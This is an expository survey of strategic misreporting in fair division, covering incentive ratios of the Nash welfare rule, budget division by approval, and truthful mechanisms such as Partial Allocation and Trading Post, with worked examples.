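### Lying about where a piece begins

A planner who divides separate goods knows in advance what they are. In cake cutting, agents report how much they value each part of a continuous resource, such as a plot of land, and these reports determine which parts the rule treats as uniform. An agent can therefore lie about where those parts begin and end, as well as how much it values them.

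Suppose a cake runs from 0 to 1. One agent values the left quarter at a rate of 3 per unit of length and the rest at a rate of 1, while another values the cake at a rate of 1 throughout. If both are honest, the first agent gets only the left quarter, worth 0.75 to it. If the first agent claims to value the whole cake evenly, the rule treats the cake as one uniform piece and gives each agent half. The first agent then gets a value of 1 if it happens to get the left half, a gain of a third, but only 0.5 if it gets the right half.

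Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, proved that this extra freedom does not raise the incentive ratio above 2, even if the rule has to hand out the whole cake. They show that the liar's piece contains a part with half its value that the liar would still get under honest reports if the rest of the piece were removed from the cake. Adding cake never lowers anyone's utility under the Nash rule, so the liar's utility from reporting honestly is at least half of what it gets by lying.

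For two agents, they also found an envy-free rule with a ratio of only 4/3, whereas lying to the Nash rule can gain an agent a factor of 3/2. Each agent marks the point that splits the cake into two parts it values equally. The agent with the left mark gets everything to the left of that mark, and the other agent gets everything to the right of the right mark. The rule then splits the stretch between the marks so that each agent gets a share it values at no less than half the stretch.

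### Dividing a budget by approval

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, study a public decision like the choice of radio station in the gym. Voters mark the projects they like, a rule divides a budget of 1 among the projects, and each voter's utility is the share spent on projects they like. In the gym, nobody could gain by naming another station because each person liked exactly one, but voters who like several projects can gain by free riding.

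For example, suppose one voter likes projects B, C and D, a second likes only B, a third likes A and C, and a fourth likes A and D. The Nash rule gives half of the budget to A and half to B, so each voter's utility is 1/2. If the first voter hides its approval of B, each project gets a quarter. B still gets money because the second voter supports it, so the first voter's utility rises to 3/4.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the incentive ratio is 2 here as well, and that it stays at 2 if voters can report any concave utility function. They use proportional fairness instead of prices, and a slight refinement of their argument gives an exact limit. Let $u_j$ be the agents' utilities when everyone is honest, and $v_j$ their true utilities after agent $i$ lies. Proportional fairness at the honest outcome gives

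$$\frac{v_i}{u_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{v_j}{u_j} \le n,$$

so agent $i$ can gain a lot only if the others lose a lot. To limit their losses, let $w_j$ be the utilities the others would have if the rule ignored agent $i$ altogether. The outcome after the lie is proportionally fair for the reported utilities, so $\sum_{j \ne i} w_j/v_j \le n$. The geometric mean of these $n - 1$ ratios is therefore at most $n/(n-1)$. The product of the $w_j$ is at least as large as the product of the $u_j$, so the geometric mean of the ratios $v_j/u_j$ is at least $(n-1)/n$. Their ordinary average is at least as large, which gives

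$$\frac{v_i}{u_i} \le n - \frac{(n-1)^2}{n} = 2 - \frac1n.$$

The argument also applies to divisible goods and cakes. For goods, the earlier example shows that the limit cannot be lowered, so the exact ratio is 3/2 for two agents and 1.99 for a hundred.

Other rules for dividing a budget can have much higher ratios.

| Rule | How it divides the budget | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Everything goes to the project with the most approvals | 1 |
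| Nash | Maximizes the product of utilities | 2 |
| Egalitarian | Maximizes the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on | Grows with the number of projects |
| Maximum payment | Each voter controls $1/n$. The most approved project takes its supporters' shares, then the most approved among the remaining voters, and so on | Grows with the number of voters |
| Fair utilitarian | Each voter controls $1/n$ and spends it on its most approved projects. Voters who have not yet spent gain weight until another project catches up | Grows with the number of voters |

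Suppose 47 of 100 voters approve only A, 3 approve A and B, 48 approve B and C, and 2 approve only C. Under the maximum payment rule, B has the most approvals and gets 51% of the budget. A then gets 47% and C gets 2%. If one of the two voters who want only C also approves A, then A ties with B at 51 approvals. If A wins the tie, A gets 51% and C gets the other 49%, because all 49 remaining voters approve C. The lie multiplies the voter's utility by 24.5. Under the Nash rule, the same lie would lower C's share from 40% to about 32%.

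The utilitarian rule is strategyproof because voters who submit only approvals cannot exaggerate how much they like an option, but the rule can give nothing to 49% of the voters. Florian Brandl and coauthors proved in 2021 that no strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule can guarantee every voter positive utility.

Aziz and colleagues also show that the ratio is at least 2 for the Nash rule and for any other rule that maximizes a sum $\sum_i h(u_i)$, with $h$ increasing and strictly concave. This includes maximizing $\sum_i u_i^{0.99}$, which is almost the sum of utilities. The bound comes from adding more projects and voters to the example with A, B, C and D in the same pattern. Honest reports always give the first voter a utility of 1/2. After the lie, A gets no more than any of the projects like C and D, so its share approaches zero as more of those projects are added. The first voter likes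 everything except A, so the voter's utility approaches 1.

The ratio is also at least 2 for any rule that satisfies average fair share, which requires that any group of voters who all approve the same project have an average utility of at least the group's share of the electorate. The same lower bound applies to efficient rules with a weaker guarantee for groups, if they treat all voters equally, treat all projects equally, and are unaffected by projects that get no money.

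In almost every simulated election, some voter could gain by lying to the Nash rule, but the gain was never large. The egalitarian and maximum payment rules allowed much larger gains. The fair utilitarian rule did far better on average than in its worst case.

### Obvious lies about indivisible goods

The limit of 2 does not hold when goods are indivisible. Suppose one heir values a painting at 50 and a clock at 1, and another values them at 100 and 1. The Nash rule gives the painting to the second heir and the clock to the first, for a product of 100. If the first heir claims to value the painting at 200, the rule gives it to that heir instead, whose utility rises from 1 to 50. With larger valuations, the gain can be arbitrarily large. Maximizing the sum of utilities does not limit the gain either, because an agent who is outbid on every good gets nothing by being truthful but can get something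 by exaggerating.

Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, ask instead how easily an agent can find a profitable lie. A rule is obviously manipulable if some lie gives an agent a better best case or a better worst case than telling the truth, across all the reports the others might make. An agent can find such a lie without knowing anything about the others.

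Every rule that always maximizes Nash welfare is obviously manipulable, for any number of agents. Suppose two heirs are dividing a painting and a clock, and the first heir values the painting at 6 and the clock at 4. If she reports honestly, her worst case is that the other heir wants only the painting, which leaves her with the clock. If she claims to want only the painting, the other heir can get it only by making the same claim. If the rule breaks this tie in her favor, the lie raises her worst case from 4 to 6.

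The lie can also be less extreme. In an example with three agents, one of them values four goods at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If it is honest, it may get only the third good, worth 2. If it reports 2, 2, 1 and 1, it always gets goods whose true value to it is at least 2.9. To see why, suppose it got only one of the goods it reports at 1, while another agent held the other such good, g, and a good h that the liar reports at 2. Moving g to the liar would double its reported utility, so in a Nash allocation the other agent must value g at least as much as h. Moving h instead would triple it, so the other agent must also value h at least twice as much as g, which is a contradiction.

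Maximizing the sum of utilities is not obviously manipulable for three or more agents if each agent's values must add up to 1 and the rule breaks ties suitably. Whatever an agent reports, the others might outbid it on every good, so its worst case is always zero utility. At best, it gets everything except its least favourite good, and this can happen when it reports honestly.

With two agents, maximizing the sum of values fails the test, because neither agent can report a higher value than the other for every good. An agent with values of 0.7 and 0.3 may get only the second good if it reports honestly. If it reports 1 and 0, it at least ties for the first good.

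If agents' values don't have to add up to 1, maximizing utilitarian welfare passes the test of not being obviously manipulable for any number of agents, because each agent's best case is to get everything it wants and its worst case is to get nothing. But without that limit, exaggerating helps in many cases between these extremes, so passing the test is weak evidence that people will be honest. Round-Robin does better than maximizing either utilitarian or Nash welfare, since it is not obviously manipulable and its incentive ratio is 2, but it can be wasteful.

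### When agents can only say yes or no

For goods worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, Halpern and colleagues made the Nash rule strategyproof by changing how it handles unwanted goods and ties. Their version discards goods nobody wants. Among the allocations with the highest Nash welfare, it picks one that gives the first agent in a fixed order as much as possible, then the second, and so on. No group of agents can lie in a way that benefits all of them.

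Halpern and colleagues showed that no version of the Nash rule is strategyproof if it has to hand out every good, including those no agent claims to want. Suppose agent 1 wants goods A, B and C, agent 2 wants B and C, and agent 2 has priority. If both are honest, agent 1 gets A and agent 2 gets B and C. If agent 1 denies wanting A, the agents get one each of B and C, and a rule that can discard goods throws A away, so agent 1 gains nothing. If the rule had to give A to someone, agent 1 might get it as well and so gain by lying.

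The general proof follows chains of goods. Suppose an honest agent gets $k$ goods. Consider a group that starts with this agent and everyone who has fewer goods, and that keeps adding anyone who holds a good a member wants until nobody is left to add. The group holds every good its members want. Nobody in it has more than $k + 1$ goods, and only agents with higher priority than the first agent can have $k + 1$. Otherwise the rule would have passed goods along a chain to someone with fewer goods or higher priority.

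The first agent can get $k + 1$ goods that it really wants by lying only if another member of the group loses one. Halpern and colleagues show that a chain connects the liar to such a member, who now has at most $k$ goods. If that member has fewer than $k$, passing a good back along the chain would raise the product. If it has exactly $k$, it had $k + 1$ before the lie, so it has higher priority than the liar and the tie-breaking rule would pass a good back to it. Either way, the rule would not have chosen the allocation that benefits the liar.

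Voters dividing a public budget can gain by lying even when they give only yes-or-no answers. The voter who hid its approval of B still benefited from the money B received, whereas an agent who denies wanting a private good never gets it.

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige independently found the same rule in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) and extended it to submodular valuations in which each extra good adds either 0 or 1. For example, students who work as museum guides may want as many shifts as possible but can work at most two a week. The rule still maximizes Nash welfare for these valuations, and no agent can gain by lying.

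Other rules share this success. With additive yes-or-no valuations, every Pareto efficient allocation maximizes the sum of utilities, because each wanted good goes to someone who wants it. The Nash rule determines only how evenly the goods are spread. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026) point out in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations: Characterizations* that leximin and every rule that maximizes a sum of strictly concave functions make the same choice.

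They also prove that any rule that always satisfies EF1 and strategyproofness must maximize Nash welfare if it meets three further conditions. It must hand out exactly the goods that someone wants, it must not depend on the goods' names, and its allocation must not change when an agent stops wanting a good that it was not getting. Efficiency and envy-freeness alone do not guarantee maximum Nash welfare. For example, if agent 1 wants the first four of eight goods and agent 2 wants the last six, the Nash rule gives them four each, but giving two to agent 1 and six to agent 2 is also efficient and envy-free.

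When values depart slightly from yes-or-no, an agent can gain a little by lying. If every wanted good is worth between 1 and $1 + \varepsilon$, Babaioff and colleagues show that rounding the values down to 1 and applying the rule limits this gain to a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$. Larger differences make lying harder to prevent. Halpern and colleagues report that with just three possible values for a good, the only strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule is a serial dictatorship, in which agents take everything they want in a fixed order.

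## Truthful mechanisms and equilibria in allocation

A planner can stop agents from misreporting their valuations under the Nash rule by penalizing misreports. Without money in the model, the penalty has to be taken from the goods. The planner can also let agents report strategically and measure Nash welfare at equilibrium, when no agent wants to change their report. With additive valuations, both approaches come within a constant factor of the best geometric mean of utilities for divisible goods, but they can fail badly for indivisible ones.

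### Keeping part of a Nash bundle

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, introduced the Partial Allocation mechanism for divisible goods. It has three steps:

1. Compute the Nash allocation from the agents' reports. Let $u_j$ be agent $j$'s utility in it.
2. For each agent $i$, compute the Nash allocation of all the goods among the other $n - 1$ agents. Let $u_j^{-i}$ be agent $j$'s utility in that allocation.
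3. Give agent $i$ only a fraction $f_i$ of every good in its Nash bundle and discard the rest, where

$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{j \ne i} u_j}{\prod_{j \ne i} u_j^{-i}}.$$

The fraction is at most 1, because the others' best product without agent $i$ is at least as large as their product with it. An agent keeps its whole bundle if its presence doesn't reduce the others' product, and half of it if its presence halves that product.

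To see why nobody gains by lying, fix the others' reports and let $x$ be the Nash allocation that follows from agent $i$'s report. If $v_i(x)$ is the agent's true utility for its bundle in $x$, it ends up with

$$f_i\, v_i(x) = \frac{v_i(x)\prod_{j \ne i} u_j(x)}{\prod_{j \ne i} u_j^{-i}}.$$

Agent $i$'s report does not affect the denominator. The numerator is the Nash product computed with agent $i$'s true utility, which the rule maximizes when agent $i$ is honest. A lie makes the rule maximize a different product, so lying can't increase the numerator.

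The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does the same for the sum of utilities, by charging each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others. Taking logarithms of agent $i$'s final utility gives

$$\log v_i(x) - \Bigl(\sum_{j \ne i}\log u_j^{-i} - \sum_{j \ne i}\log u_j(x)\Bigr),$$

where the bracket is the others' loss in log utility. Partial Allocation is therefore the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism for agents whose utilities are logarithms, with discarded goods in place of payments.

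The proof requires only that an agent who keeps a fraction of a bundle keeps the same fraction of the bundle's utility. This holds for additive valuations and for valuations of goods that an agent needs in fixed proportions, such as processor time and memory for a computing job. Cole and colleagues also prove that the mechanism is envy-free in both cases.

### Why everyone keeps at least 1/e

Proportional fairness limits how much the others can gain when agent $i$ leaves. Let $r_j = u_j^{-i}/u_j$ for each of them. Agent $i$'s own utility falls to zero, so the proportional fairness inequality says that the other $n - 1$ ratios add up to at most $n$. Their average is at most $n/(n-1)$, and their geometric mean can't be higher than that. Their product is therefore at most $(n/(n-1))^{n-1}$, which gives

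$$f_i \ge \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \ge \frac1e \approx 0.368.$$

The first bound is 1/2 for two agents, 4/9 for three and 0.387 for ten. The mechanism's approximation ratio for the geometric mean is thus at most $e \approx 2.72$.

The worst case is a single good that everyone wants. Each agent's Nash share is $1/n$, and it would be $1/(n-1)$ if someone left, so all the ratios equal $n/(n-1)$. If ten people share a uniform cake, each gets less than 4% of it and the mechanism discards 61%.

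The mechanism also works with unequal weights, and it guarantees agents with more weight a larger fraction of their Nash bundles. If one of two agents has three quarters of the weight, that agent keeps at least 63% of its Nash bundle and the other keeps at least 42%.

### What Alice and George lose

Alice and George each value the whole cake at 10, and the Nash allocation gives them utilities of 7.5 and 5. Without Alice, George's utility would be 10 instead of 5, so Alice keeps 1/2 of her bundle. Without George, Alice's utility would be 10 instead of 7.5, so George keeps 3/4 of his. Both end up with a utility of 3.75.

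Alice now has 5/12 of the chocolate, while George has 1/8 of it and 3/4 of the vanilla. The mechanism discards the remaining 11/24 of the chocolate and a quarter of the vanilla. Cutting both flavours in half would give each of them a value of 5 and waste nothing. An equal split is also truthful, since it ignores the reports.

Partial Allocation does better when tastes differ more. If George valued the chocolate at 1 and the vanilla at 9, the Nash allocation would give each of them a value of 9. Under Partial Allocation, they would each keep 9/10 of that, or 8.1, compared with 5 from an equal split. In larger groups, the equal split's geometric-mean ratio is highest, at $n$, when every agent wants a different good, and Partial Allocation discards nothing in that case.

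With two agents, a planner can use whichever mechanism is better. Suppose the Nash allocation gives them shares $a$ and $b$ of the value they each put on all the goods. Under Partial Allocation both end up with a share $ab$, and under an equal split both get 1/2, so they always agree on which is better. The planner can use Partial Allocation if the reported $ab$ is above 1/2 and split equally otherwise. A liar would get either 1/2 or a Partial Allocation share no larger than its honest one, while honesty already gives it the larger of the two. The geometric-mean ratio is

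$$\frac{\sqrt{ab}}{\max(ab,\, 1/2)} \le \sqrt2 \approx 1.41,$$

whereas each mechanism on its own has a ratio of 2.

Partial Allocation can also help approximate the largest possible sum of utilities. Cole and colleagues combined it with a rule that lets a randomly chosen agent take their favourite half of the goods. For two agents who each value the full set of goods at 1, this guarantees 62% of the largest possible sum, and they later raised the figure to 2/3. Rules that only let one agent choose from a fixed menu can't guarantee more than half.

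### How much a truthful mechanism can guarantee

Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism for $n$ agents can guarantee every agent more than $(n+1)/(2n)$ of its Nash utility, which is 3/4 for two agents.

Suppose two agents divide two special goods, one for each agent, and a great many ordinary goods. Each agent values its own special good at 1, all the ordinary goods together at 1, and the other agent's special good the same as a single ordinary good. The Nash allocation gives each agent its special good and half of the ordinary goods, for a utility of 1.5.

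Suppose a truthful mechanism guarantees everyone a fraction $\rho$ of their Nash utility, and agent 1 claims that its special good is ordinary too. For these reports, the Nash allocation gives agent 2 its special good and agent 1 everything else, so the mechanism must give agent 1 about a fraction $\rho$ of everything else. We can assume that this includes a fraction $\rho$ of agent 1's special good, because averaging the mechanism over all relabelings of the goods makes it treat goods with the same reported values alike without affecting the guarantee or truthfulness. Agent 1 then gets a utility of about $2\rho$ by lying, so it must get at least that much by reporting honestly. By the same argument, so must agent 2. But they can't both get more than 1.5 when both are honest, so $\rho \le 3/4$. With $n$ agents, the honest Nash utility is $1 + 1/n$ instead of 1.5, which gives the general limit.

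The best possible guarantee is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75 for two agents and between 0.368 and 0.5 for very large groups. These limits apply to the worst-treated agent. A mechanism might achieve a better geometric mean by treating a few agents worse, and Cole and colleagues considered this perhaps the most interesting question they left open.

A planner who can tolerate some lying can discard less. Let each agent keep a fraction $f_i^c$ of its Nash bundle, for some $c$ between 0 and 1. Its final utility is then

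$$v_i(x)^{1-c}\,\bigl(f_i\,v_i(x)\bigr)^c.$$

Since the Nash rule has an incentive ratio of 2, a lie can at most double $v_i(x)$, and it can't raise $f_i v_i(x)$ at all. The incentive ratio is therefore at most $2^{1-c}$, and everyone keeps at least $e^{-c}$ of their Nash utility. At $c = 1/2$, a lie gains at most 41% and everyone keeps at least 61%, so Alice would get 5.3 and George 4.3. Bei and colleagues established this trade-off. They also proved that no deterministic mechanism with an incentive ratio of $2^{1-c}$ can guarantee everyone more than $2^{-c}$ of their Nash utility, which is 71% at $c = 1/2$.

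Partial Allocation is no longer truthful in cake cutting, because an agent who lies about which parts of the cake it values may keep the best of its piece and lose only the worst. Bei and colleagues put the mechanism's incentive ratio between 1.44 and 2.72. A lottery that gives each agent its entire Nash piece with probability $f_i$, and nothing otherwise, restores truthfulness. The agent is then equally likely to keep every part of its piece, so lying can't raise its expected utility.

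### Goods in high demand

Much less waste is necessary when many agents compete for a few goods. Cole and colleagues designed the Strong Demand Matching mechanism for this case. Every agent has a budget of 1, and every price starts at 1. Each agent must spend its whole budget on one good that gives it the best value for money, so a good with price $p$ has room for $p$ buyers, rounded down. If some goods have too many buyers, their prices rise by a common factor until one of them has room for another buyer or some buyer finds a different good equally attractive. Once every agent has a place, each gets a fraction $1/p$ of its good.

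Alice and George both want the chocolate at first. When its price reaches 1.5, George gets equally good value from the vanilla, which still costs 1. He takes all the vanilla, worth 4 to him, and Alice gets 2/3 of the chocolate, worth 6 to her. Both have 80% of their Nash utility.

If every good has a price of at least $k$ in the market corresponding to the Nash allocation, the mechanism guarantees everyone $k/(k+1)$ of their Nash utility. In the Czech privatization, which had far more participants than firms, prices above 1,000 would have brought this guarantee above 99.9%. The guarantee is much weaker when the number of goods is close to the number of agents, because prices are then near 1.

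For just two goods, an earlier mechanism gives all agents the same fraction of their Nash utility, which is at least $n/(n+1)$. More elaborate versions guarantee fractions of 0.828 for two agents and 0.775 for three. The 0.828 guarantee exceeds the limit of 3/4 because the proof of that limit requires many goods.

### Letting agents lie

Truthful mechanisms remove the incentive to lie, but the lies they prevent may do little harm. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, measured this harm by the price of anarchy, which is the best possible geometric mean of the agents' utilities divided by the geometric mean in the worst Nash equilibrium.

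They call the Nash rule for divisible goods the Fisher market mechanism, because it amounts to computing a market equilibrium from the reports. With additive valuations, its price of anarchy is at most 2. To prove this, let $u_i^*$ be agent $i$'s true Nash utility, $u_i$ its utility in some equilibrium, and $c_i$ what its true Nash bundle would cost at the equilibrium prices. Suppose agent $i$ instead reports its true values for the goods in that bundle and no interest in anything else. Its budget is only 1, so the goods that become more expensive rise by at most 1 in total, and the bundle now costs at most $c_i + 1$. The agent can afford a fraction $1/(c_i + 1)$ of it, and gets something at least as good. Since no change of report helps in equilibrium,

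$$\frac{u_i^*}{u_i} \le c_i + 1.$$

The agents' Nash bundles contain each good once, so together they cost $n$. The ratios therefore add up to at most $2n$, so their average is at most 2, and so is their geometric mean.

The price of anarchy can be as high as $e^{1/e} \approx 1.44$. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the agents each want a single, different good. Each of the others has a favourite good that hardly anyone else wants, and cares very slightly about the first group's goods. In one equilibrium, the others hide their interest in their favourites, get them for almost nothing and spend nearly all their money on the first group's goods. Each agent in the first group then gets only a fraction $x$ of its good. The geometric mean falls by a factor of $(1/x)^x$, the same expression as in the limit on rounding for indivisible goods.

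The Fisher market mechanism works badly when agents need goods in fixed proportions. Suppose $n$ agents each want a different single good, but all claim to need every good in equal amounts. Each gets $1/n$ of every good, although each could have had all of the good it wants. These claims form an equilibrium, because an agent who asks for only its own good still gets just $1/n$ of it. The price of anarchy is therefore $n$.

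Trading Post, a mechanism that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1977, avoids this problem. Agents divide their budgets among the goods instead of reporting values, and each good is split among them in proportion to what they spend on it. In the last example, if all agents spread their money evenly over the goods, any agent can get more than half of its own good by moving all its money there. Brânzei and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for all concave valuations, provided at least two agents want each good. When agents want goods in fixed proportions, the planner can bring the price of anarchy as close to 1 as they like.

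That last result requires a small entrance fee, the minimum an agent must spend on a good to get any of it. Without the fee, there may be no equilibrium, because an agent with no real competition for a good can keep gaining by spending a little less on it.

The table compares these mechanisms for Alice and George. In the equilibrium of the Nash rule, George tells his best lie from the previous section, and Alice cannot gain by changing her report in response. In the Trading Post equilibrium, Alice spends 94% of her budget on chocolate and George spends 71% of his.

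| Mechanism | Alice | George | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule, honest reports | 7.5 | 5 | 6.12 |
| Nash rule, equilibrium | 5 | 6.67 | 5.77 |
| Trading Post, equilibrium | 5.29 | 5.88 | 5.57 |
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong Demand Matching | 6 | 4 | 4.90 |
| Partial Allocation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Here both equilibria do better than all three truthful mechanisms. In general, if agents always benefit from more of a good, every equilibrium of either market gives each agent at least $1/n$ of its value for all the goods.

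But agents have to reach an equilibrium first, and George needs to know Alice's values for his lie to work. He doesn't need to know anything about her under a truthful mechanism. Brânzei and colleagues therefore ask whether a truthful mechanism could approximate the best Nash welfare well without discarding anything.

### Indivisible goods

For indivisible goods, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a bounded approximation ratio for Nash welfare, even with two agents and two goods. Suppose two heirs must divide a painting and a clock, and both prefer the painting. The mechanism must give each heir one item, or the product of their values is zero. A strategyproof mechanism cannot let an heir win the painting by reporting a stronger preference for it, so the same heir must get the painting however strong the two preferences are. If that heir values the painting at 2 and the clock at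 1, while the other values them at 1,000,000 and 1, the geometric mean of their values is 1.41. Swapping the items would raise it to 1,000. The yes-or-no valuations of the previous section avoid this problem because nobody can report a stronger preference.

Truthfulness also limits fairness. Georgios Amanatidis and coauthors showed in 2017 that every deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates all the goods to two agents is built from two procedures. In the first, one agent picks a bundle from a fixed menu and the other gets what remains. In the second, each agent starts with a fixed bundle and they swap if both want to. With $m$ goods, no combination of these procedures can guarantee both agents more than about $2/m$ of their maximin shares. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* shows that these mechanisms cannot guarantee envy-freeness either, even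 up to any fixed number of goods.

Randomization helps if agents care only about expected utility. A planner can run Partial Allocation as if the goods were divisible and use the resulting fractions as probabilities. Expected utilities are then the same as with divisible goods, so nobody gains by lying, and the geometric mean of these expected utilities is at least $1/e$ of the highest achievable with whole goods. But some agents may end up with nothing, so researchers have recently looked for mechanisms that are truthful in expectation and also guarantee something in every outcome.

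*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) gave a truthful-in-expectation mechanism that always gives each agent a fraction of its maximin share. That fraction is 2/3 for two agents and falls roughly as $1/\ln n$ for large groups of $n$ agents. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, September 2026) improved the result for large groups by guaranteeing 1/6 for any number of agents.

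In Ma and colleagues' mechanism, each agent nominates its $n - 1$ favourite goods. An agent's chance of getting a good starts at $1/n$, rises by $1/n$ if it nominates that good, and falls by $1/(n(n-1))$ for each other agent that does. With three agents, for example, a good that only one agent nominates goes to that agent with probability 2/3 and to each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent's nominations affect its own chances only through the $1/n$ increases, so it does best by nominating its true favourites.

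These probabilities alone could still leave someone with nothing. The mechanism correlates the draws so that agents who miss out on their most valuable goods get enough of their less valuable ones. It uses the reported values to correlate the draws without letting them change any agent's chance of getting a particular good. Ma and colleagues credit OpenAI's models with drafting a mechanism that guaranteed 1/7, and GPT-6 Pro with finding the final figure of 1/6 after the researchers had improved the method.

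Giving each agent their maximin share guarantees little about Nash welfare, however. In the example with the painting and the clock, each heir's maximin share is the value of the clock alone, so giving the painting to the wrong heir still satisfies the guarantee. It appears to be an open question whether a mechanism that is truthful in expectation can keep the expected geometric mean within a constant factor of the optimum for any number of agents.

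Truthful mechanisms do better when values are random than in the worst case. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (Halpern, Psomas and Zhang, 2026) assumes that there are many goods and that all values are drawn independently from the same distribution. For two agents, a deterministic truthful mechanism can then achieve about 85% of the largest expected sum of utilities, and no such mechanism can guarantee more. For larger groups, the paper gives a mechanism that achieves about 75%. If honesty only has to be best on average over the others' possible values, a mechanism can achieve almost the whole sum and is very likely to be envy-free. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2025) allows agents' values to be correlated and gives a randomized mechanism that is truthful in expectation and very likely to be envy-free. Neither paper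 gives a ratio for Nash welfare.

Nash welfare is easy to approximate when agents' valuations differ only in scale. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods Among Strategic Agents* (Barman, Ghalme et al., 2019) studies auctions in which each bundle has a publicly known size, such as its expected number of clicks on an advertisement, and each agent has a private value per unit. The product of utilities is then the product of the private values times the product of the bundle sizes, so the planner can choose bundles that come as close to the best Nash welfare as desired without knowing the private values. Agents' reports determine only who gets which bundle, which affects the sum of utilities but not the product, and payments give agents an incentive to report truthfully.

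Researchers have also begun to study equilibria for indivisible goods. *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (2026) concerns agents who take turns picking goods, and *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents* (2026) concerns a procedure that passes bundles around cycles of envious agents. Both focus on fairness. Nash welfare can be arbitrarily far below the optimum in equilibria of the Nash rule. Suppose the heir who only slightly prefers the painting claims to want nothing else. The only allocation with a positive product then gives that heir the painting and the other heir the clock. If the other heir also claims to want only the painting, the allocations tie, and the claim doesn't help if the rule breaks ties in favor of the first heir. The geometric mean is again 1.41 instead of 1,000.
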